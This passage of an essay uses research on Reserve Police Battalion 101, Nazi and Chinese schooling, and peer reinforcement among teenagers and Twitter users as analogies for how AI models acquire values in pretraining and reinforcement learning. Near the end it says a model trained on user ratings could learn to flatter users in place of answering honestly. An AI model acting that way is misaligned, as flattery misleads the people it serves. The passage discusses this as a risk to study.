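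Division of labour made the later operations easier on the men. Twenty years afterwards they still described Józefów with horror, but they spoke of the ghetto clearances as if they had hardly been there, often saying "I was only in the police cordon there." Repetition also made the killing routine. Browning said in an interview on the Psychiatry Podcast that this happened within weeks, and that the men confused one massacre with another so badly that he had to date them from survivors' testimony. Since few of the men had seen combat before Józefów, he regards their brutality as a result of the killing rather than its cause.

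A man can get used to killing without approving of it, and what the policemen told prosecutors in the 1960s is poor evidence of whether they approved of it in 1942. Better evidence comes from letters that a photographer in Reserve Police Battalion 105 sent his wife from Lithuania in 1941, which Browning described in the same interview. In the summer, the photographer wrote that he could not be so tough and was giving bread to his two Jewish servants, aged 13 and 15. When the mass shootings began, he wrote about them and asked his wife not to show that part of the letter to their daughter. By the autumn, he had filmed an execution and called the film a fine souvenir for the children.

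Nobody had ordered this man to collect souvenirs, and he wanted his children to have something he had earlier wanted to hide from them. That suggests his values had changed as well as his behavior, though he was one man in another battalion and may have been showing off. Browning explains such changes by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs. A man who sees no way out of his unit can relieve that discomfort by changing his beliefs.

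Most of the men gave in to Trapp's speech at Józefów, which was the equivalent of a prompt. The months of killing that followed were closer to further training and seem to have changed some of them.

### Why so few refused

Browning estimates that between 10% and 20% of the men did not become killers, including those who avoided shooting without openly refusing. His main explanation for the rest is conformity. The battalion had to carry out the massacre no matter who stepped out, so a man who refused was leaving the "dirty work" to his comrades, who were also his only company in occupied Poland. Refusing could also look like a moral reproach, so most refusers said they were too weak to shoot. This kept them on tolerable terms with the others, but it confirmed the idea that a stronger man would have done it.

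It also made men less likely to follow others who refused. In Milgram's laboratory almost everyone rebelled after two fellow teachers had done so, whereas at Józefów about a dozen men stepped out and hundreds stayed where they were. Later, the authorities tolerated individuals who abstained but prosecuted anyone who urged others to abstain, for undermining morale.

Authority also played a part. Trapp was a weak but popular commander, and he told the men that the orders came from the highest level. Browning nevertheless gives more weight to conformity, partly because several men said they had worried about what their comrades would think, even though obedience was the better excuse in court. One said he had not wanted to seem a coward, and another said he had been cowardly.

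### Goldhagen's account and Browning's reply

The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen studied much of the same testimony for *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and concluded that the men killed because they thought it was right. In his view, most Germans had long held an "eliminationist" antisemitism, the belief that Jews were a powerful and unchangeable danger and that Germany had to be rid of them. He argued that Hitler's state only had to activate this belief. *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996) contains the papers that he and Browning gave at a symposium in April 1996.

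Goldhagen points to behaviour that went beyond what orders required. One member of Battalion 101 recalled that so many men volunteered for firing squads that some had to stay behind. Photographs of the battalion's operations hung on a wall so that the men could order copies. On a death march from the Helmbrechts camp in the last weeks of the war, guards with orders to treat their prisoners well killed 275 of 580 Jewish women, but none of the roughly 600 non-Jewish women who had set out with them. Goldhagen also argues that peer pressure cannot make a group do what its members disapprove of, because the pressure has to come from someone who approves.

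Browning agrees that many ordinary Germans killed voluntarily but denies that this kind of antisemitism is enough to explain it. The battalion's men also killed Poles, which hatred of Jews cannot account for. In January 1943 some of them were on their way to the cinema when they heard that Poles had shot a German policeman. They went to the village of Niezdów and killed 12 to 15 elderly Poles, mostly women, before going on to the cinema, although word arrived partway through the killing that the policeman was only wounded.

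Browning's second example is weaker. The battalion included 14 young men from Luxembourg, who had not grown up in German culture. The only witness to describe their role in any detail, a German, said they were present at every action. Two of the Luxembourgers later wrote memoirs that listed their acts of dissent but never mentioned refusing to shoot, and Browning infers from this that the group shot Jews like everyone else.

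The best independent witness is Oswald Rufeisen, a Jew who passed as a Pole and worked for eight months as an interpreter at a German police post in Mir, in what is now Belarus. He had no motive to excuse the policemen. He reported that three of the 13 policemen consistently stayed away from operations against Jews and that nobody bothered them for it. Some of the others were enthusiastic, but he had the impression that the men considered killing Jews dirty and preferred not to discuss it. The post was small, but the proportion who abstained is close to Browning's estimate for Battalion 101, an estimate Goldhagen had dismissed as baseless.

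Rufeisen's account also helps answer Goldhagen's point about peer pressure. If nobody talks about a killing, each man can see that the others take part but not that they dislike it. A group can then enforce a standard that few of its members privately accept.

The two scholars also disagree about how to use the interrogations. Goldhagen excluded statements in which a man excused himself, unless other evidence supported them. This precaution is sensible with suspects, but it removes most of the evidence of reluctance before the analysis starts. Browning cites a policeman who at first remembered only a few minor deportations. Two days later he came back uninvited and said that at Józefów he had deliberately missed his fourth victim, run into the woods and vomited. Browning's reading also has a gap, because the interrogators hardly asked about antisemitism and the men hardly mentioned it.

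If Goldhagen is right, the men's upbringing had already given them murderous values and the war gave them the chance to act on those values, so the battalion is not an example of corruption. Browning's account is that most of the men had acquired ordinary decent values, which then failed under pressure. The men's distress at Józefów fits Browning's account better, although Goldhagen attributes it to squeamishness about blood. Squeamishness does not so easily explain why men shot when their officers were present but disobeyed standing orders and let people live when nobody was watching.

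Goldhagen is still right that it mattered who the victims were. Browning agrees that years of propaganda, and then the war, had led the men to feel they owed Jews nothing. He doubts that formal indoctrination did more than reinforce this, since none of the surviving training material prepared policemen to shoot Jewish women and children. The men may have sincerely believed that killing innocent people is wrong while letting their government decide who counted as innocent.

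### Refusers, compliers and eager killers

Browning divides the men into three groups. The largest group shot when their officers assigned them to but did not look for opportunities to kill. A smaller group became eager, volunteered for firing squads and joked about the killing over meals. Some of these men had started out reluctant. Lieutenant Gnade, for example, once hurried his men away from Minsk to keep them out of a massacre, but later became the battalion's most sadistic officer. The third group avoided shooting, and it grew over time, so repetition did not harden everyone. Most of its members still rounded people up and stood guard while others fired.

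Nobody gave these men psychological tests, and only a few refusers explained themselves, so it is uncertain why they behaved differently. Two refusers said they had businesses at home and did not need a police career. One of them, a reserve lieutenant named Buchmann who had asked for other duties the night before Józefów, added that he already knew many Jews through his work. Browning suspects Buchmann stressed his career partly to avoid condemning former comrades who were on trial. Age probably mattered too, since the captain of Buchmann's company usually left the older men behind.

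Staying out of the killing did not always reflect better values. Captain Hoffmann, an ambitious SS officer, had crippling stomach cramps when his men went out to kill, but he tried to hide them and fought to keep his command. Buchmann objected openly, and Trapp shielded him from these operations. But when Trapp was away and the Security Police gave the orders, even Buchmann led his men to a shooting.

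The penalties for refusing were mostly small. One man got extra guard duty and no promotion, and his officers regarded him as "no man". Buchmann got a transfer back to Hamburg and was later promoted.

### After the war

Almost all the men survived and went home, and many stayed in the police. Poland tried four of them for killing 78 Poles and executed Trapp in 1948. Prosecutors in Hamburg began investigating the battalion in 1962 and brought 14 men to trial in 1967. The court convicted most of them but sentenced only five to prison, for five to eight years. The courts later reduced those sentences.

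Browning found much self-pity and little remorse in the interrogations. The men tended to think they were unlucky because one state had sent them to Poland and another later wanted to punish them for what they did there. Some said the questioning had given them nightmares, and one killed himself before his second interview. Another said he had not thought about what they were doing at the time and only years later began to consider that it was wrong.

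The men's return to civilian life is weak evidence that their earlier values had survived or recovered, because in postwar Hamburg they were no longer being asked to kill, and they said almost nothing about the people they had killed.

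## Schooling under the Nazis and its lasting effect on beliefs

Most of the men in Reserve Police Battalion 101 had formed their moral outlook before Hitler took power. German children born in the 1920s and 1930s encountered Nazi ideas at school, often before any others. Their later beliefs are therefore evidence about how people first acquire values, for which the nearest equivalent in AI is pretraining.

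In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (2015), the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth compared the attitudes in old age of Germans who went to school under the Nazis with those of Germans born earlier and later. Their summary for general readers, *Taught to hate* (2015), quotes an arithmetic exercise from a Nazi classroom that referred to Jews as "aliens". Pupils had to work out the percentage of Germany's inhabitants who were Jewish in 1933, given figures of 499,682 Jews and 66,060,000 inhabitants.

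Such teaching was hard to escape. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, 97% of public school teachers had joined the Nazi teachers' league by 1936. The Hitler Youth grew from about 100,000 members to more than 2 million during 1933 and later became compulsory. Of the 105 pages in its training handbook, 45 were about race. Peter Becker, a former member, recalled in testimony published by the museum that by 15 he "had become a Nazi without ever really being aware" of it.

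### Comparing birth cohorts

In 1996 and 2006, the German General Social Survey asked a representative sample seven questions about Jews, each answered on a scale from 1 to 7. Voigtländer and Voth used the answers of 5,300 people whose parents and grandparents were German, living in 264 towns and cities. They averaged each person's seven answers into a broad score for antisemitism, with 7 the highest.

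They also counted "committed anti-Semites", who answered 6 or 7 to each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they are partly responsible for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims for money. About 4% of respondents met this definition. Among those born in the 1930s the share was about 10%, more than double that of people born in the decade before or after, and about three times that of people born after 1950.

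The gaps remained when Voigtländer and Voth adjusted for sex, education, town size and several other differences.

| Comparison | Difference in share of committed antisemites | Difference in broad score |
|---|---|---|
| Born 1930–39, against everyone else | 5.8 percentage points | 0.35 |
| Born 1930–39, against others born before 1950 | 3.9 percentage points | 0.20 |
| Born 1920–39, against everyone else | 4.4 percentage points | 0.37 |

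The middle row is the most cautious estimate. Antisemitism has generally declined from one generation to the next, so a comparison with people born in the 1970s overstates the effect of growing up under the Nazis.

Perhaps people become more prejudiced as they age. Bergmann, Heyder and colleagues, in *Antisemitism in East and West Germany*, explain why it is difficult to separate the effects of age and generation. In any single survey, the earlier generations are also the older people, so a steady rise in antisemitism with age would look the same as a steady decline across generations.

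But ageing does not easily explain why committed antisemitism peaks among people born in the 1930s and is lower among those born before them. Reuband (2008) analysed a survey about readers of the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer* and also found antisemitic attitudes more often among younger respondents than older ones. Bergmann and colleagues cite surveys in which people over 65 were clearly more antisemitic than others in 2002. The difference faded in later years, as people with no Nazi schooling reached that age.

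Men born in the 1920s had spent longer in Nazi schools than those born in the 1930s, and their average score was high. Yet they included no more committed antisemites than usual, whereas women of the same age included more. To explain this, Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the most fanatical young men volunteered for the Waffen-SS, where casualties were very heavy. As evidence, they show that fewer men of this generation survived to be surveyed in places with more antisemitic activity under the Nazis.

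The comparison cannot separate the effect of school from that of the rest of a Nazi childhood. Someone born in 1939 was six when the war ended and had barely started school, if at all. Voigtländer and Voth reply that even preschool children can dislike outsiders, and that people who grew up under the Nazis remembered nationalist instruction at five or six. But the same children also lived through bombing, defeat and foreign occupation, any of which could have affected how they felt about Jews.

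To test whether general propaganda was responsible, Voigtländer and Voth checked whether the effect was larger in towns with more radio subscribers, cinema seats or Nazi Party members per person. It was not, and they conclude that schools and youth groups probably caused most of the effect. They had to infer this by elimination because every district had Nazi schools, so there was no district without them to compare.

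### A cleaner test in China

A Chinese reform allows a better test of the effect of lessons alone. Between 2004 and 2010 the government replaced high school politics textbooks, partly to give students what it considered correct political views. Provinces switched in different years, and only for students just starting high school, so two people a year apart at the same school could study different textbooks.

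Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University in 2013. For student *i*, who started high school in year *c* in province *p*, they modelled each attitude *y* as

*y*ᵢ꜀ₚ = γ꜀ + δₚ + β · New꜀ₚ + εᵢ꜀ₚ

Here γ꜀ is whatever students who started in the same year share, and δₚ is whatever students from the same province share. New꜀ₚ is 1 for students who had the new textbooks and 0 for the others, and εᵢ꜀ₚ is individual variation. β is the effect of the textbooks, which is positive if attitudes moved further in the direction the government wanted than they did in provinces that did not switch textbooks at the same time.

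The table gives most effects in standard deviations, which measure how much students' answers vary. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the textbooks had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of the new textbooks | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government officials | 0.25 standard deviations | 0.006 |
| Belief that China is democratic | 0.21 standard deviations | 0.004 |
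| Belief that officials are public-spirited and bribery is rarer | 0.16 standard deviations | 0.015 |
| Doubt about unrestrained democracy | 0.16 standard deviations | 0.067 |
| Scepticism about free markets | 8.7 percentage points | 0.034 |
| Sense of unity with ethnic minorities | 0.06 standard deviations | 0.40 |
| Concern for the environment | −0.16 standard deviations | 0.10 |
| Political activity | 0.08 standard deviations | 0.38 |
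| Avoiding stocks and bonds | 0.21 standard deviations | 0.006 |

Trust in charities, banks, foreign investors and people in general did not change, so the textbooks did not make students more trusting overall. The students also reported no change in how their teachers taught, which suggests that the textbooks' content was responsible.

Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, which measure the share of people who would not otherwise have held a view but did because of the textbooks. The median rate across questions was 8%, and the rate was above 20% for more than a quarter of them. Earlier research had estimated a rate of 3–8% for the effect of Fox News on American voters.

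Students did not reliably absorb the messages that the books repeated most. The phrase "Chinese ethnic group" appeared once in the old books and 100 times in the new ones, and "homeland" went from one mention to 51, but students' sense of identity did not change significantly. Mentions of "rule of law" rose only from zero to ten, yet trust in officials rose. The environmental message may have failed because it got too little space, since "environmental protection" appeared just four times.

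The design is cleaner than the German one, but the results are still uncertain. Only 18.6% of undergraduates responded. When the researchers recruited another 347 students in dormitories, the effects went in the same direction for 8 of 12 outcomes, but doubt about ordinary people's political judgement appeared to fall rather than rise. A more cautious calculation, which allows for similarities among all students from the same province, raises the p-value to 0.06 for trust in officials and 0.07 for free markets. Students might also have given the answers they thought the authorities wanted, but 65% rated their trust in local government at 3 or less out of 5, which suggests that many did not.

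Most of the outcomes are stated attitudes. Political conduct did not measurably change, though students had few opportunities to vote or campaign. However, they bought fewer stocks and bonds, which fits their greater scepticism about markets.

### How long the effects last

The Chinese students answered within four years of leaving school, whereas the Germans answered more than half a century after the Nazi regime fell. After the war, the Allies had deliberately tried to change the Germans' minds, including through compulsory democracy training for the young. By 1996 nobody was pressing them to blame Jews for the Holocaust. Their answers are therefore better evidence of a value they endorsed than the same answers would have been in 1940, although a survey cannot show what they would have done.

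Voigtländer and Voth can show that some of the effect of Nazi schooling remained, but not how much had disappeared, because they have no comparable survey from 1945. This is a weaker claim than Voth's comment to the Associated Press, reported in The Forward's *Germans Who Grew Up in Nazi Era More Anti-Semitic*, that "the striking thing is that it doesn't go away afterward." The 10% who were committed antisemites might be nearly everyone who ever held such views, or what was left of a much larger group.

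Comparing East and West Germany gives weak evidence of how far later influences can undo early ones. Bergmann and colleagues report that the oldest generation in the East was less antisemitic than the same generation in the West. The communist government's official anti-fascism could have caused this. But even before 1945, the East had a larger working class and voted further to the left.

Poland provides better evidence that the content of lessons can matter for decades. In *Long-lasting effects of indoctrination in school*, Costa-Font, García Hombrados and Nicińska (2024) studied a mid-1950s reform that removed communist indoctrination and left the rest of the curriculum unchanged. They compared children born on either side of the school enrolment cut-off. According to a summary by DELab, a research centre at the University of Warsaw, a year of schooling with less indoctrination raised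 the chance of completing higher education by 1.42 percentage points compared with a year in the old system. It also raised the chance of being in the labour force nearly 50 years later by 1.69 points. These effects are small and concern education and work rather than beliefs.

German antisemitism also outlasted the people who went to Nazi schools. In towns where the 1930s generation included many committed antisemites, Voigtländer and Voth found more antisemitism even among residents born after 1975. The link remained after they accounted for how each town voted before the First World War. Their earlier paper, *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (2012), found evidence that parents passed these attitudes to their children. This fits Pope's description of culture as training data for the next generation.

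If AI models are like people in this respect, developers cannot assume that fine-tuning will remove whatever a model picked up in pretraining.

### The influence of existing beliefs

Several parties with an exclusively anti-Jewish programme competed in German elections between 1890 and 1912, and in some districts they won more than 40% of the vote. In the modern surveys, just over 2% of people were committed antisemites in the third of places where these parties had done worst, compared with nearly 8% where they had done best.

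A Nazi childhood also seems to have had a larger effect in those places. In the version of Voigtländer and Voth's analysis that adjusts for other differences, the gap between people born in the 1930s and everyone else is

gap in percentage points = 4.3 + 0.4 × the parties' average vote share in per cent

The gap is 4.3 points in places with no antisemitic vote and 8.3 points in places where that vote was 10%. Local prejudice therefore made the teaching more effective, but the teaching appears to have worked without it too.

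Voigtländer and Voth explain this by confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits what one already believes. But children who started school in 1936 were born after the 1912 election and could not have held beliefs from that time. The prejudice belonged to their parents and neighbours, so children in these districts may have heard the same message at home and in class. Alfons Heck, who rose to a high position in the Hitler Youth, later wrote that children like him never had a chance unless their parents resisted, and that few parents did.

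The statistical evidence is also less secure for districts than for generations. Neighbouring towns tend to be alike, so the 264 towns provide less evidence than 264 independent ones would. In *The standard errors of persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2025) warn that many studies linking places to their distant past may not control for this adequately and may find strong relationships that are spurious. Voigtländer and Voth's district results are only moderately above the usual threshold for statistical significance, so correcting for the similarity between neighbouring towns could make them non-significant.

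Evidence from radio is more direct, because many listeners were adults with views of their own. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) found that Nazi broadcasts led ordinary citizens to commit antisemitic acts and denounce Jews to the authorities. The broadcasts were most effective where antisemitism had historically been high and backfired where it had been low. This might also be why Voigtländer and Voth found no overall effect of radio, since increases in some towns could have cancelled out decreases in others.

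The Chinese study does not show the same pattern. Students whose parents belonged to the Communist Party and students who followed foreign media had different political views from other students, but the new textbooks did not affect either group significantly more or less than others. The survey covered fewer than 2,000 students, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

The German evidence suggests that the same training documents could affect two AI models differently, depending on what the models had already learned. Documents added to encourage good behaviour might work best when much of the text a model has already learned from supports that behaviour.

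### Why most did not become extremists

About nine in ten Germans born in the 1930s were not committed antisemites when surveyed. But the standard for "committed" was strict enough to exclude someone who answered 7 to two of the questions and 5 to the third. The generation's broad score averaged about 3.5, against 3.15 for other Germans, so its average member was slightly on the tolerant side of the midpoint but less tolerant than other Germans.

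That difference is roughly 0.3 standard deviations, close to the effect of the Chinese textbooks on trust in officials. A small shift in the average can greatly increase the number of people with extreme views. If attitudes followed a bell curve, moving everyone by 0.3 standard deviations would raise the share beyond a cut-off for extreme views from 3.6% to about 6.7%. The adjusted estimate for the 1930s generation is higher, at about 9.4%. The calculation is rough because the two measures use different questions, but it suggests that a general shift accounts for around half of the extra extremists and that some people moved much further than average.

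An AI developer could therefore miss a mild change across a model's answers by counting only extreme outputs, or miss a rare but dangerous response by looking only at the average.

Fewer than nine in ten children may have resisted Nazi teaching at the time. Some may have believed it and later changed their minds, some may have hidden their views from the interviewer, and some of the most convinced had died in the war.

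## Peer approval among delinquent teenagers and online

Teenagers teach each other, usually without meaning to, whereas in Nazi Germany and China a government chose the lessons and teachers delivered them. When a boy describes a theft and his friend laughs, the laugh rewards the boy for telling the story, and he may soon tell another. This is peer reinforcement, in which approval from equals makes a behaviour more frequent. It closely resembles reinforcement learning in AI. Psychologists have studied peer reinforcement among delinquent teenagers since the 1990s, and more recently among social media users.

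### Laughter between friends

Dishion, Spracklen and colleagues filmed 186 boys aged 13 and 14 as they talked with a friend (*Deviancy Training in Male Adolescent Friendships*, 1996). Coders marked each topic as normal or rule-breaking and recorded whether the listener laughed or paused. When both boys in a pair had been arrested before, rule-breaking talk led to laughter, which led to more rule-breaking talk. In the other pairs, the boys laughed at ordinary talk. Pairs that rewarded rule-breaking talk more often also engaged in more of it.

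The researchers then followed the boys for two years. Those whose conversations had shown the pattern reported larger increases in delinquency, even after the researchers adjusted for the boys' initial delinquency. Thomas Dishion, the psychologist who led the work, called the process "deviancy training". He later described a typical case at a workshop summarised in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Building Capacity to Reduce Bullying* (2014). A child mentions something deviant, a friend laughs, and the child makes the story wilder to get another laugh. Dishion considered this normal behaviour and said it can start as early as kindergarten.

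The adjustment for earlier delinquency matters because delinquent boys tend to end up together anyway. According to the review *When Being Bad Feels Good*, well-behaved children often reject antisocial ones, who then seek out friends like themselves. But the adjustment may not be enough, because a boy who is about to get into more serious trouble may already find theft funnier than other boys do. His laughter would then predict his later delinquency without causing it.

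Longer studies have the same limitation. *Adolescent growth in new forms of problem behavior* tracked at-risk children from age 10 to 18. Drug use, risky sex and arrests later increased faster among those with deviant friends early on, and deviancy training at 14 statistically accounted for the connection.

Peers can also spread rule-breaking just by example. *Determinants of Rule‐Breaking in Adolescence* measured how adolescents' rule-breaking varied with that of their peers. Younger adolescents broke the rule 17.6% of the time when most peers followed it and 67.2% when most broke it. Among older ones, the rate rose from 30.3% to 79.0%. But 28% of the younger group and 18% of the older group followed the rule whatever the others did. The adolescents whose behavior depended on their peers were responding to their situation, as most of Milgram's teachers were, so their choices are weak evidence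 that their values changed.

### Two trials of helping teenagers

If friends train each other in delinquency, a programme that brings delinquent teenagers together might do harm. Dishion, McCord and Poulin (1999) argued in *When interventions harm* that two controlled trials had shown such harm.

The first was the Adolescent Transitions Program in Oregon. The researchers randomly assigned 119 families with a high-risk young teenager to a group for parents, a group for teenagers, both groups, or a set of videos and written materials. They also recruited 39 more families, without random assignment, as a second comparison group. The groups met for 12 weeks. By the end, teenagers in the teenage groups reported more smoking than those in the comparison groups, and a year later their teachers reported more bad behaviour. Poulin, Dishion and Burraston found that the increases in smoking and teacher-reported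 delinquency continued over three years. Teenagers who started with little delinquency were especially affected, as one would expect if they had the most to learn from the others.

The second trial, the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study in Massachusetts, had begun in 1939. *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) describes its design. The founder, Richard Cabot, a doctor, thought that a devoted adult friend could keep a boy out of trouble. His staff matched boys in pairs on their health, family, neighbourhood and behaviour, then tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get help. Wartime shortages later forced the staff to reduce the study to 253 pairs. Counsellors visited each boy in the treatment group about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They tutored the boys, took them on trips and advised their parents.

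The programme did not reduce crime. Eleven years after it ended, 107 of the men who had received help had been convicted of a serious crime, compared with 95 of those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the late 1970s, the criminologist Joan McCord traced the men again and found that the treated men were more likely than the untreated men to have symptoms of alcoholism or mental illness and to have died before 35. Equal numbers in the two groups had been convicted of a crime, but *Deviancy training* (Gottfredson, 2010) reports that 78% of the treated men with a criminal record had committed at least two crimes, compared with 67% of the untreated ones. Two-thirds of the treated men who answered McCord's questionnaire nevertheless said the programme had helped them.

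McCord came to suspect the summer camps. Nearly half of the treated boys had gone to one, and boys with little supervision could have spent hours there impressing each other with stories of bad behaviour. Those who went once did no worse than their matched partners, but for those who went more than once, the ratio of bad outcomes relative to their partners was 10 to 1. However, the counsellors chose who went, and they may have sent the boys who were already getting into trouble. Also, nobody recorded what the boys said to each other at the camps.

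### The case against harm from group treatment

Weiss, Caron and colleagues (2005), in *Iatrogenic Effects of Group Treatment for Antisocial Youth*, disputed both trials. ("Iatrogenic" means caused by treatment.) In Oregon, the clearest sign of harm was that the teenagers said they smoked more. A carbon monoxide breath test, which is harder to fake, also showed more smoking, but the difference was not significant. After a year, teachers reported worse behaviour but parents did not. Several of the later effects were only marginally significant, and the researchers had formed the hypothesis of harm after seeing the data.

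The evidence from Massachusetts is weaker still. Most of the boys' treatment took place one-to-one, and high-risk boys did not dominate the camps. The harm also appeared only after about 30 years, much later than one would expect if friends had caused it by influencing each other. The American Psychological Association's *Group interventions for troubled adolescents* (1999) quotes Dishion as saying that the boys who got the most attention for the longest time had the worst outcomes. Weiss and colleagues reply that counsellors may have given more attention to boys who were already doing badly. The early deaths may also have been due to chance. When Welsh and colleagues traced the men into old age, they found no significant difference in mortality between the two groups, including in deaths before 40.

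Weiss and colleagues then combined 66 studies of treatments for badly behaved young people, about half of which involved a peer group, to test whether such groups do harm. The average benefit was 0.79 standard deviations with a peer group and 0.68 without one, and treatments with a peer group were less likely to have a negative result (8% compared with 12%). The researchers ran 18 tests in all, checking whether harm depended on the participants' age and sex, the type and length of treatment, and other features. Seventeen gave no support for harm. The other was a marginal result suggesting that group treatments were most likely to do harm at about age 11.

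This is good evidence against the claim that group therapy usually makes teenagers worse, but it doesn't rule out harm in some groups. About 87% of the group treatments used structured methods, such as practising social skills, which give participants less time to entertain each other. Only six of the groups mixed antisocial and well-behaved children, too few to test well whether the mix of children matters. Weiss and colleagues also looked separately at delinquent or aggressive children aged 10 to 14 in groups made up entirely of such children, where they most expected harm. The average benefit in these groups was 0.52, compared with 0.79 elsewhere. The difference was not significant, but with only 11 such treatments, the analysis could have missed a real difference.

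A group can also weaken a good treatment without making anyone worse. At the 2014 workshop, the psychologist Kenneth Dodge described a trial of Coping Power, a programme that teaches aggressive children social skills. Researchers randomly assigned 20 schools, with 360 children in total, to deliver it either to individuals or to groups of aggressive children. A year later, the children taught individually had improved much more. Dodge also cited a review in which 42% of prevention programmes had negative effects. That figure is weaker evidence of harm than it seems, because if a treatment helps only slightly on average, many small studies of it will show negative results by chance.

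Weiss and colleagues are convinced by the evidence that teenagers reinforce each other's bad behaviour outside treatment. Part of their argument depends on it, because they reason that a delinquent teenager already spends much of his free time with his friends, so a weekly session with similar teenagers adds little. The dispute is therefore more about therapy groups than about peer reinforcement.

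### After-school programmes and youth prisons

Denise Gottfredson, a criminologist at the University of Maryland, looked for deviancy training in an after-school programme. Her team randomly offered 447 pupils at five middle schools near Baltimore either a place in the programme, which included lessons designed to prevent drug use and violence, or occasional recreational events. After a year, the programme had made no significant difference to behaviour, attitudes or school results.

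Observers watched about 3,000 five-minute stretches of the programme. When someone was violent, the other children usually responded in ways that encouraged it, while the adults in charge mostly stayed neutral. For milder bad behaviour, 55–57% of the children's responses were encouraging in lessons and academic work, compared with 69–76% in recreation and other looser activities.

The adults sometimes joined in. The leader who taught the prevention lessons most faithfully and got on best with the children also tended to laugh and smile at their stories about drugs. At that site, children in the programme were more likely than the control group to believe that their peers found illegal and risky behaviour normal and acceptable. The leader had not argued for drug use, but may have taught the children the opposite of the lessons by laughing at their stories.

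Gottfredson warned that this evidence is suggestive at best. Violence may have disrupted the activities and made them less structured, rather than the lack of structure causing violence, and the result at one site may have been a fluke. She proposed an experiment in which some teachers would let children talk freely about bad behaviour and approve of it, while others would teach the same material but not allow this.

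Youth detention provides a natural experiment on peer influence because young offenders' peers vary without a researcher arranging it. In *Building Criminal Capital behind Bars* (2009), Patrick Bayer, Randi Hjalmarsson and David Pozen analysed the records of more than 8,000 young people who served time in 169 Florida facilities. Officials do not assign people to facilities at random, so comparing facilities would be misleading. The researchers compared people held in the same facility at different times, whose peers differed because of who happened to arrive or leave.

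People with a history of burglary were more likely to commit burglary again within a year of release if they had served time alongside more burglars. There were similar effects for petty theft, drug crimes, aggravated assault and serious sex offences. Fellow inmates mainly influenced people who had already committed the same type of crime. In the Oregon trial, the least delinquent teenagers changed most, but that may be because smoking is much easier to take up than burglary. The Florida records cannot show how the influence worked. Inmates may have admired each other's crimes, but they may also have exchanged techniques and contacts.

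### How many delinquent teenagers stop

Most teenagers who break the law do not become lifelong criminals. The Pathways to Desistance study, led by the psychologist Edward Mulvey, followed 1,354 young people in Philadelphia and Phoenix whom the courts had found guilty of serious offences. Over the three years after their court cases, about 91% reported either little offending or a decline, while fewer than one in ten kept offending at a high rate. Fewer than 91% stopped completely, since some only cut back, and people may underreport their crimes. But these were serious offenders, so teenagers who steal sweets or smash windows should be at least as likely to stop.

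*The developing adolescent brain* summarises the psychologist Terrie Moffitt's view that most teenage offending is a temporary response to circumstances. In her account, teenagers mature physically years before they gain adult independence, so they copy rebellious peers to show that they are no longer children. They usually stop when they take on adult roles. Teenagers may also know that an act is wrong but find it harder to resist when friends are present.

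If so, much of what friends reinforce is conduct rather than values, but values can change too. *Antisocial cognition as a mediator of the peer influence effect* reports that beliefs supporting conflict with peers account for part of the influence of delinquent friends. Young people who behaved worse were also more likely to adopt such beliefs later. This resembles Browning's explanation that the policemen in Battalion 101 may have changed their beliefs to fit what they were doing.

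The high rate of recovery is reassuring about people, but it may not apply to models. A teenager's social world changes when he gets a job or has a child, and he keeps learning from it. A released model's bad habits usually persist until its developer retrains it.

### A worked example of learning from approval

A small difference in approval can matter a great deal if it is repeated often enough. In the 1950s, Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller proposed a simple type of learning rule that shows how. Suppose someone posts remarks online that are either outraged or calm. At first 20% are outraged, so the probability *p* that the next remark is outraged is 0.2. Other users approve of 60% of the outraged remarks and 50% of the calm ones. Each approved remark makes that kind of remark slightly more likely next time:

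- After approval for an outraged remark, *p* rises by 0.02 × (1 − *p*).
- After approval for a calm remark, *p* falls by 0.02 × *p*.
- After a remark that gets no approval, *p* stays the same.

When *p* is 0.2, approval for an outraged remark raises *p* by 0.016, and approval for a calm one lowers it by 0.004. Out of 100 remarks, about 20 are outraged and 12 of those win approval, which raises *p* by 0.192 in total. The other 80 are calm and 40 of them win approval, which lowers *p* by 0.160. The net gain is 0.032, so by the end of the 100 remarks the outraged share has risen to about 23%. Calm remarks receive more than three times as much approval, but outrage grows because each outraged remark is more likely to be approved (60% versus 50%).

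In general, the average change per remark is

change in *p* = 0.02 × (0.6 − 0.5) × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Repeating this calculation gives the following results.

| Remarks made | Share that are outraged |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 500 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 65% |
| 1,500 | 83% |
| 2,000 | 93% |

Someone who posts ten times a day would reach 1,000 remarks in just over three months. If users approved of both kinds equally, the average change would be zero. Any one person's use of outrage would still fluctuate by chance, and a few people would give it up altogether after an unlucky start.

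The rule describes only a change in the speaker's conduct and does not cover what the speaker believes. The same arithmetic applies to a model trained on user ratings if users like flattering answers slightly more than honest ones.

Many real people would stop well before 93% because they dislike being angry all the time or do not want to say things they don't believe. Under other standard learning rules, the person estimates how much approval each kind of remark earns, and the share of outraged remarks levels off once those estimates are accurate. Researchers therefore have to measure how far approval moves real people.

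### Outrage on Twitter

Likes and shares make approval unusually easy to count. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users of Twitter (now X), using software to identify moral outrage, meaning anger at a perceived wrong. Users who received more likes and shares for outrage were more likely to express it later. The effect was small. When the approval a user got for outrage doubled, their outrage the next day rose by about 2–3%. But many users post every day for years, and a tweet that spreads widely can bring far more than double the usual approval.

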